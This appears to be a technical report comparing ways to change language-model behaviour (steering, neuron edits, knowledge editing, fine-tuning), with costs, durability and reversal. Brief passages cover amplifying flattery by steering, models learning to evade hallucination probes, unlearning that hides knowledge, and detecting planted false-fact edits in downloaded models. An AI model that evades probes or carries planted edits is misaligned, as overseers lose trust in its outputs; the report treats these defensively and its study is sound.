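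A feature's label describes when the feature is active, but may not predict what happens when someone turns it up. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. In their study of emergent misalignment, OpenAI's researchers tested features experimentally and kept those that changed the model's behaviour most.

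Choosing features without such a test seems to work badly. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of changing behaviour, two of which used sparse autoencoders. One used the feature whose label matched the wanted concept, and the other the feature that best separated examples with the concept from those without it. On Gemma 2 2B, neither raised a combined score, which runs from 0 to 2, by as much as 0.1. The 500 test concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder features for Gemma models, so the comparison should have suited these methods.

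### Broad traits and exact wording

Steering works much better for a general tendency than for a particular word. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this with SteerEval, a set of 72 targets covering personality, sentiment and features of language. Each target belongs to one of three levels. For personality, these might be autonomy (a broad trait), presenting decisions as one's own (a manner of expressing it) and using the term "self-authored" (an exact wording).

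A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for the target trait, instruction-following and fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores for Gemma 2 9B. The harmonic mean is low if any one score is low, so a method can't do well by producing the trait in an unreadable answer.

| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
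| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Steering, difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| Steering, trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

The figures for each level are averages of the published scores for the three subject areas. The paper's text gives slightly different averages, with the score for difference-of-means steering falling from 2.76 on broad traits to 0.07 on exact wording. By either calculation, this kind of steering does no better on exact wording than leaving the model unchanged.

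On broad traits, RePS matched the plain prompt on all three models tested. With three examples added, the prompt did better than RePS on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B but not on Gemma. On Gemma, RePS also scored higher than both prompts for how a personality trait is expressed (3.48 against 3.21 and 3.27). Steering is therefore the better choice for some targets, though they are hard to identify in advance.

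The goblin habit spans these levels. A vector could probably make a model less whimsical, which is a broad trait, but "no goblins, though dragons are fine in a fantasy story" is closer to exact wording. SteerEval doesn't show whether steering would work here, because its exact-wording tests require a method to insert a rare term, while fixing the goblin habit requires suppressing one. A vector that reduces whimsy in general might remove both the goblins and the jokes that users liked.

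### Traits that respond and traits that don't

The 50 behaviours that Bas and Novak studied ranged from formatting habits to imitations of famous people. They compared steering with a one-line prompt that told the model who to be, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. These are the results for four of their five groups:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
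|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A vector might make the model sound like a scientist without making it recall what Curie discovered. The same reasoning suggests that a steering vector is a poor way to tell a model that Daniel Osei runs Norvik. Results for formatting habits, the fifth group, varied widely. Steering reliably produced double spacing but was often worse than the prompt at producing capital letters.

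Even where steering worked, it made the answers worse in other ways. Averaged over all the trials, the steered model's answers scored 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted GPT-4 model. Coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompts. An answer can score highly for extraversion and still ignore what the user asked. But the averages may include steering strengths that no sensible operator would choose, in which case a well-tuned vector would do less harm. Bas and Novak also steered only one layer of one small model.

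Flattery and invented facts were among the easiest behaviours to amplify, which is worrying if an attacker can reach the model's activations. It's less clear what this means for a developer who wants to reduce them, because the study measured how well vectors bring out a behaviour, and subtracting a vector may not work as well as adding it.

### What steering breaks

SteerScope, the October 2026 test suite Yang and colleagues built for their 23 methods, checks whether a method damages behavior unrelated to its target. It measures fluency, relevance, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to attempts to get harmful answers. The tests use two versions of Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights.

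Any steering method that produced more of the target behaviour than a well-written prompt also did more damage overall. On the larger model, A-PSR, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts on every layer, raised the behaviour score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but worsened the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger settings generally increased both the behaviour and the damage.

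That average weights 11 measures equally, so someone who cares mainly about one of them could rank the methods differently. Some methods beat the prompt on particular abilities. Weak steering occasionally improved abilities it wasn't meant to affect, and the gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. If any small disturbance could produce these gains, they would have survived the reversal, so the wanted behaviour and the other abilities probably share directions.

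The damage can also depend on language. The researchers trained each method in English, then tested it in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The figures in this table are for the smaller model and are changes on scales from 0 to 2. Each pair gives the loss in English, then the average loss in the other languages.

| Method | Gain in target behaviour, English | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
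|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The wanted behaviour mostly carried over to the other languages. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods in the full comparison, and fluency fell more for nine. A company that tested its goblin vector only in English might remove the goblins in every language without noticing that its Korean answers had become worse.

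The simplest vectors, which come from averages, generally had the worst trade-off between effect and damage. But they need no training, and the difference of means keeps much of its effect with only a few examples. The concepts in this comparison may also put steering at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues point out that concepts taken from sparse autoencoder features are often narrow, and in their results steering does worst on narrow targets.

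### Single dimensions and single neurons

A steering vector changes every number in the hidden state, including many that have nothing to do with the habit. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried changing fewer. Their starting point is that multiplying a matrix by an activation *x* adds up its columns:

*Wx* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + ...

where *W*₁ is the first column, and so on. Each number *x*ᵢ controls how much of one column enters the result, and different columns make different words more likely.

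In a test on Llama 2 7B with yes-or-no reading questions, the unchanged model got 70.5% right. Steering all 128 numbers in the output of one attention head raised the score to 71.6% or 73.7%, depending on the method. Changing only the 84th number raised it to 74.5%. Changing four helpful numbers together raised it further, but adding two harmful ones brought it down again.

That example probably makes the idea look better than it is, because the researchers found the 84th number by trying about 32 of the 128, and the best of 32 results will be partly due to luck. Their full method, AUSteer, picks numbers that are consistently higher or lower in good examples than in bad ones. It did well on the researchers' own tasks, which include reasoning and open-ended writing, but it was among the methods that missed the 0.1 cut-off in the SteerScope comparison on Gemma 2 2B. Finding the numbers that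 improve an answer to a yes-or-no question may be easier than finding the ones that produce a style.

A neuron in an MLP works in much the same way, adding one fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by an amount that depends on the text. Many researchers gave up on neurons because a single one often responds to several unrelated things, and turned to sparse autoencoders to separate those things. Cammarata, of Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, reach a similar view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

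Work at Anthropic suggests the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering open-weight models with the fixed vectors of single neurons worked about as well as trained methods. If this holds up, a developer could look for a neuron that promotes creature words and turn it down without any training.

Turning down a neuron may also change behavior the developer wanted to keep. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. A neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time (in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases), but turning this one down would affect both topics. Shone and Dunlap also found that developers usually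 have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A habit that appears across every topic may be spread across at least as many.

### Making the change last

A steering vector works only while the software keeps adding it. The simplest way to make it permanent is to add it to a bias, a constant vector in the weights that many layers add to their output. Replacing the bias *b* with *b* + α*z* has exactly the same effect as steering at that layer, including the same side effects, since the change still reaches every token.

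Weight arithmetic takes a difference between two models instead of two sets of activations. To make a model less toxic, a developer fine-tunes a copy on toxic text, subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights, and then moves the original the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ)

If a weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.56 in the toxic copy, then subtracting half the difference (λ = 0.5) changes it to 0.47. Researchers have used this method to reduce toxic output from GPT-2. For the goblin habit, the copy would be trained on answers full of creatures. The method has the same weakness as steering vectors, because the difference between the models includes everything the copy learned from those answers, such as their length and tone. DINM trains only one MLP layer, so it changes less of the model, but it needs pairs of safe and unsafe responses.

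Persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, can also prevent a habit from forming. The 2025 paper that introduced them proposed adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then removing it when the model is deployed. If the added vector already makes goblin-filled answers likely, those answers produce little loss, so gradient descent does less to build the habit into the weights.

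Inoculation prompting, which rests on the same logic as adding a persona vector, left behind misbehaviour that some prompts could still trigger. Nadaf's removal of harmful directions during training kept the model from learning its task. Adding a persona vector is a different intervention, but a developer who uses one should test for both problems.

A lasting change to the weights may also hide a behaviour without removing it. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to suppress the knowledge but leave it in place.

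### A habit edited out of a small model

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported breaking a model's habit with a much smaller change to its weights. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, and rewrite some of them without ordinary training (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, or roughly 130,000 numbers. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

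The edit reduced the model's habit of repeating itself but did not teach it mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the original model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems, compared with 33.1% for the edited model. This is an unusually clear case of a behavioural edit because the habit is measurable and the reduction was large.

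But there was an easier way to get the same result. The model looped when it wrote out long reasoning, a mode that is off by default in Qwen. With that mode off, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52% under the same length limit. Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The edit seems to have worked on Qwen because one specific fault was keeping the model from using abilities it already had. The scores don't show what else the edit changed, since a model's other answers can change while its mathematics improves.

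### Goodfire's case for designing models from the inside

Goodfire believes that developers should be able to make this kind of change routinely. It invites customers on its product page to "Build AI models the way you write software". In the approach it calls intentional design, researchers would use a model's internal features to see what it is about to learn from a training example, then change what it learns. With the goblins, this would mean noticing during training that a reward for nerdy humour was also strengthening a feature for creatures. Goodfire describes this approach as a long-term goal.

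Its main evidence so far concerns hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Training a model to avoid them is expensive, because somebody has to check every claim. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, had the model's own activations do most of the checking. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Another model with web search labels a set of Gemma's claims as true or false. The researchers use these labels to train probes on Gemma's activations.
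2. As Gemma writes, one probe picks out claims and another estimates whether each is false.
3. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma writes a correction or a retraction into its answer.
4. Further probes grade that correction, and the grade is the reward in reinforcement learning.

The training took about 360 steps and cost around $2,500. Goodfire estimates that the same budget would have covered only three to five steps if a judge model had searched the web for each grade.

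By Goodfire's own figures, the method cut hallucinations by 58%. Its *Features as Rewards* page shows that only about 10 of those percentage points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from the corrections in the text, which kept later sentences from building on earlier mistakes, and 12.5 came from fixing the flagged claims. The full reduction also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections each time and picking the best.

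The original model, with the same probes and corrections but no new training, achieved a reduction of about 31%. Goodfire's home page attributes the whole 58% to "using interpretability to guide model training", which overstates the effect of the training. A customer who used the new weights without the probes would see much less improvement.

A common objection to this kind of training is that the model may learn to evade the probes and still make false claims. Goodfire tried to prevent this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training couldn't change the activations they read. It reports that the probes still worked on the retrained model and that scores on standard tests didn't fall. Those are good signs, but standard tests might not show a new verbal habit.

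### What Anthropic's change of priorities means for precise edits

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, explained its change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how those parts interact, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause.

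Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results.

Anthropic's team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on these translation tools on its deployed models, although Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Even partial knowledge of a model's internals can be useful. Goodfire's probes, for example, can flag a doubtful claim without anyone knowing how the model produced it.

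Partial knowledge is less help in showing that an edit is precise. Programmers can usually trace which other lines of software depend on the one they change, but nobody can yet do that for a neuron or a direction in a large model. A developer who finds a "goblin feature" can turn it down and count how often the model still mentions goblins, but can't tell from the weights what else will change. They would still have to compare the model's answers before and after the edit, in several languages and on topics unrelated to goblins.

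## Choosing a method, releasing the change and undoing it

The choice of method depends first on access to the model, and then on accuracy. Direct edits and steering normally require the model's weights, so a business that rents a hosted model is limited to prompts, retrieved notes and any fine-tuning its provider sells.

### What providers offer their customers

OpenAI is withdrawing fine-tuning in stages. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the right to start new fine-tuning jobs in January, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 eight days later. Fine-tuned versions of a model shut down with the original, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in early December would get less than six weeks' use out of the tuned model, unless it could arrange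 dedicated capacity.

According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, the company's API does not currently offer fine-tuning, though customers can ask about it. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced fine-tuning for one small model through Amazon's cloud service.

Google Cloud offers more tuning methods. Customers can tune Gemini models on example answers, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or by reinforcement learning with up to 16 reward functions at once. With reinforcement learning, a business could make the same kind of mistake as OpenAI, whose reward for a nerdy style also favoured answers that mentioned goblins. Google advises customers to find the best prompt first and to fine-tune only if they still need to.

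None of Google's tuning methods is a direct edit, and none of the repairs to public products described earlier used one. Editing researchers are cautious about using it in products. In a progress report on the field, Yao, Chen and colleagues write that significant challenges remain before these techniques can fully support practical applications. In one of their examples, a model edited to name a new chief executive often names the predecessor when the same fact comes up in a story.

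### What a 50-token rule costs

A prompt costs money on every request, whereas a change to the weights is mostly a one-off expense. Suppose a product handles 10 million requests a day and its developer adds a 50-token rule about goblins. That adds 500 million input tokens a day. At the standard rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list, the rule would cost:

| Model | Without caching | With every token read from the cache |
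|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1,000 a day | $50 a day |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4,000 a day | $200 a day |

With caching, the provider saves its computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it when another request starts with exactly the same text. On Sol, saving costs $2.50 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for ordinary processing. If the provider had to save the text again for 5% of requests, the rule would cost $110 a day instead of $50.

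The discount also depends on where the rule goes. OpenAI caches the opening of a prompt only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long, so the rule has to be part of a longer prompt. From GPT-6.2 onwards, its main interface places text from the separate "instructions" field after the conversation, and OpenAI charges the full rate for that text every time. Putting the rule in a developer message at the start costs a twentieth as much once it is cached.

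Adding a rule can even reduce the bill. At this volume, a 1,000-token prompt costs $20,000 a day on Sol because it is too short to cache. If the rule brings it to 1,050 tokens, it can be cached, and the cost falls to about $1,050 a day, plus the cost of saving the prompt to the cache.

The price of training is a poor guide to which method is cheaper, because a fine-tuned model can also cost more to run. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 costs $25 per million training tokens. Three passes over a thousand examples of 200 tokens each use 600,000 tokens and cost $15. The recipe with 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web texts would cost about $1,000 if they averaged 500 tokens. But input to a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 then costs $3.00 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for Sol. If each request contains 1,000 tokens, the difference adds $10,000 a day before caching, ten times the cost of the uncached rule.

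People who run their own models don't pay these rates, and a weight change means they no longer have to process the extra text. They still have to pay for testing, which will often cost more than the rule or the training run.

### Whether the change lasts

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts into several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated data, mainly commonsense reasoning questions, and measured how many of the direct edits still worked. The table gives success rates for 1,000 ZsRE edits.

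| Edits and model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

On average, full fine-tuning cut the success rate by 38% and LoRA by 29%, but the results varied widely between models. Full fine-tuning hardly affected the edits to GPT-J but removed most of those to Llama 2. One row of the published CounterFact results for Llama 2 repeats a ZsRE row exactly, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

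Fine-tuning seems to have erased some edits completely. GPT-2 XL scored 100% on 1,000 CounterFact edits made with AlphaEdit, but 21.9% after full fine-tuning, which is about what the unedited model scores. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that later training could undo edits even when the training data left out examples about the edited facts.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is more fragile because it stores edits in directions that ordinary text doesn't use, so fine-tuning can change those directions without raising its loss. This explanation is incomplete, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along directions that its training inputs use, so unused directions should be fairly safe. LoRA and the usual optimisers aren't limited in this way, which may partly explain the fragility. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, so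 the name "Norvik Tools" may produce a different key from the one the edit was made for. That would help explain why, in their tests, fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all of them. Freezing the edited layers therefore doesn't protect the edits. It's safer to finish the fine-tuning first, then make the edits and test them.

Compression can also disturb an edit. Operators often round weights to fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and an edit adds 0.001 to each of many weights. About nine in ten of those weights round to the same value as they would have without the edit, and the rest move by a full 0.01. The average change is still about 0.001, but rounding adds noise, which could turn a narrow preference for "Osei" back into one for "Berg". The tests should therefore run on the compressed model,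 since people will use that version.

A new model version has new weights, so a direct edit, a LoRA add-on or a steering vector made for the old version can't be expected to work on it. Prompts, stored notes and change requests carry over, though the new model may respond to them differently. A business should keep its own copies, because a provider can close the service that stores them. OpenAI, for example, set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its store of reusable prompts and its evaluation dashboard.

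Some corrections become unnecessary with a new model version and can be removed, as Anthropic's line about the US president was. Running the change request on the new model without the correction shows whether it is still needed.

### Undoing a change

Deleting a prompt line, switching off a steering vector or removing a separate LoRA file takes effect at once and leaves the original weights unchanged. To undo a direct edit, the developer restores a saved copy of the weights. This also removes every later edit, so the developer needs a list of edits to reapply.

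Saving only the weight change takes less storage. A ROME edit is rank one, so 8,000 numbers can record it in GPT-2 XL. Subtracting the change undoes the edit, apart from small rounding errors, if the weights haven't changed since. It can fail after later edits. In the two-by-two example used earlier, the first edit moved the output for the key (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and a second edit set it to (1, 4). Subtracting the first edit's change gives (−1, 4), because the second edit had already cancelled the first one's effect at that key and the subtraction removes it again. Restoring the original weights and reapplying only the second edit gives the correct output, (1, 4).

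Someone without a saved copy can try editing the old fact back in. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested this on facts from CounterFact. They inserted a false answer, then used the same method to make the model prefer the true one again. They started from a fresh model each time and scored answers by comparing their probabilities.

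| Method and model | True answer preferred after reversal | Neighbouring answers kept after the edit | Neighbouring answers kept after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.9% | 75.6% | 78.4% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 99.9% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 98.9% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.7% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| FT-L, GPT-J | 100% | 10.2% | 99.3% |

Some of these near-perfect scores are higher than restoring the original model would produce. In earlier experiments, the unedited GPT-J gave the true answer the higher probability on only about 85% of CounterFact prompts. After reversal it did so almost every time, so the second edit must have added some facts that the original model lacked.

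FT-L's 99.3% score for neighbouring answers is also misleading, since the unedited GPT-J scores only about 84%. CounterFact's neighbouring questions share the edited fact's true answer. For Danielle Darrieux, they ask about other native speakers of French, so a model that answered "French" too often would get a perfect score. The model also got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was typically 2% above the original after the edit and 8% above it after the reversal.

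ROME edits made the model collapse in 4 of 1,000 cases, with perplexity rising to thousands or millions, and reversing the edits didn't repair it. Editing the same four facts caused the collapse in both models. For one of them, about the location of a place called Arthur, average perplexity rose from about 28,000 after the edit to nearly 18 million after the reversal. Caddeo and colleagues note that all four facts concern geography, where many facts share an answer. All four subjects are also single words at the start of the prompt, which could be the cause instead because ROME takes its key from the subject's position. MEMIT caused no collapses.

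These experiments covered only one round of editing and reversal. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tests a way to remove chosen edits from models that have received many edits made with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Restoring a saved copy is still the better choice for a developer who can keep the old weights.

### Finding edits that someone else made

A company that downloads an open model may want to check whether someone has planted a false fact in it. If the company has the original weights, it can find any change by comparing them with the downloaded ones. A single ROME edit appears as a rank-one difference in one matrix.

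Edits are harder to detect without the original model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers on hidden states and output probabilities, and they reliably separated edited facts from unedited ones for four editing methods on two models. But the inspector has to know which fact to check. The paper left for future work how to detect whether a model has been edited at all, and how to detect edits from its answers alone.

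*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) tries to recover the inserted answer from the edited weights. On Qwen2.5, the method worked about as well for MEMIT edits as for ROME edits. AlphaEdit leaves a weaker trace of the new answer, so its edits are harder to identify this way.

Fine-tuning doesn't dependably remove edits from a suspicious model, because GPT-J kept nearly all its MEMIT edits after full fine-tuning. Customers of a hosted model can't inspect its weights, so they can only ask it the same questions regularly and compare the answers.

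### Matching the method to the change

The table is for a developer who wants the change that is easiest to inspect and undo, and who moves to the next method only when the first one fails its tests.

| Kind of change | Try first | Try next | Stop the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | A dated line in the system prompt, or a stored note | Fine-tuning on varied documents; a direct edit if only short, direct answers matter | The old answer returns in an indirect task or after a challenge |
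| Many facts | An outside store | Fine-tuning on all the facts together | Answers to nearby questions change more often than the agreed limit |
| A rule | The system prompt | Preference training on answers that keep and break the rule | An ordinary request, or a long conversation, makes the model break it |
| A tone | The system prompt | Preference training, or steering | Answers become less relevant or accurate in any language the product supports |
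| A disposition, such as flattery | Retraining without the faulty reward or examples, with a prompt as a stopgap | Steering | The trait returns on prompts that resemble the training data |

A customer who can't retrain the model has only a stopgap for changing a disposition, the system prompt. If the prompt fails its tests, the customer has to wait for the provider to fix the model or switch to another one.

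After the tests, the developer can send a small share of traffic to the changed version and keep the old one ready. One per cent of 10 million daily requests gives 100,000 answers a day, enough to measure a rare behaviour. The developer should decide beforehand which result will end the trial. That decision shouldn't depend only on whether users like the answers, because OpenAI's flattering update passed that test.

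### Norvik's chief executive

A business with a hosted model would first try the dated note about Osei's appointment and Berg's new job. The note belongs in the system prompt if the product deals mainly with Norvik, because it is then always included and doesn't depend on a search finding it. For a directory of thousands of firms, the note belongs in the searchable store.

The business then runs the questions in the change request, asks for a press release about a Norvik product and challenges the answer once. If the model attributes a quotation to Berg as chief executive, the change isn't ready. If a search missed the note, the business sets the system to search again whenever a draft names a firm's officers. If the model received the note but didn't use it, the business tries clearer wording, then fine-tuning if the provider allows it.

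A developer who has the weights could use direct edits for a device that answers short questions and has no room for extra context. The developer would need to make separate edits for Norvik, Osei and Berg after any fine-tuning, then test them on the compressed model. When Osei leaves, a developer using a system prompt only needs to write a new sentence, but one using direct edits should restore the saved weights and apply the current set of edits, because a reverse edit would bring back Berg.

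### The goblin habit

The habit is a disposition, so retraining is the lasting fix. Until then, a rule in the cached part of the system prompt that states its exceptions can make the goblins appear less often.

If the old version mentions a creature the user didn't ask for in one answer out of 200, it will do so about 500 times in 100,000 answers. Comparing that count with the count from 100,000 answers by the new version will show clearly whether the rule works. The developer should also count substitute creatures and read a sample of fantasy stories. If goblins have vanished from stories where users asked for them, the rule is too broad and shouldn't be released.

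Once the retrained model is ready, the developer should test it with the rule deleted. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a low goblin count comes from the training or the rule. If the count stays low without the rule, including on playful prompts like those where training first rewarded mentions of the creatures, the developer can remove the rule permanently. If the count rises, they can restore the rule the same day and keep looking for the cause.
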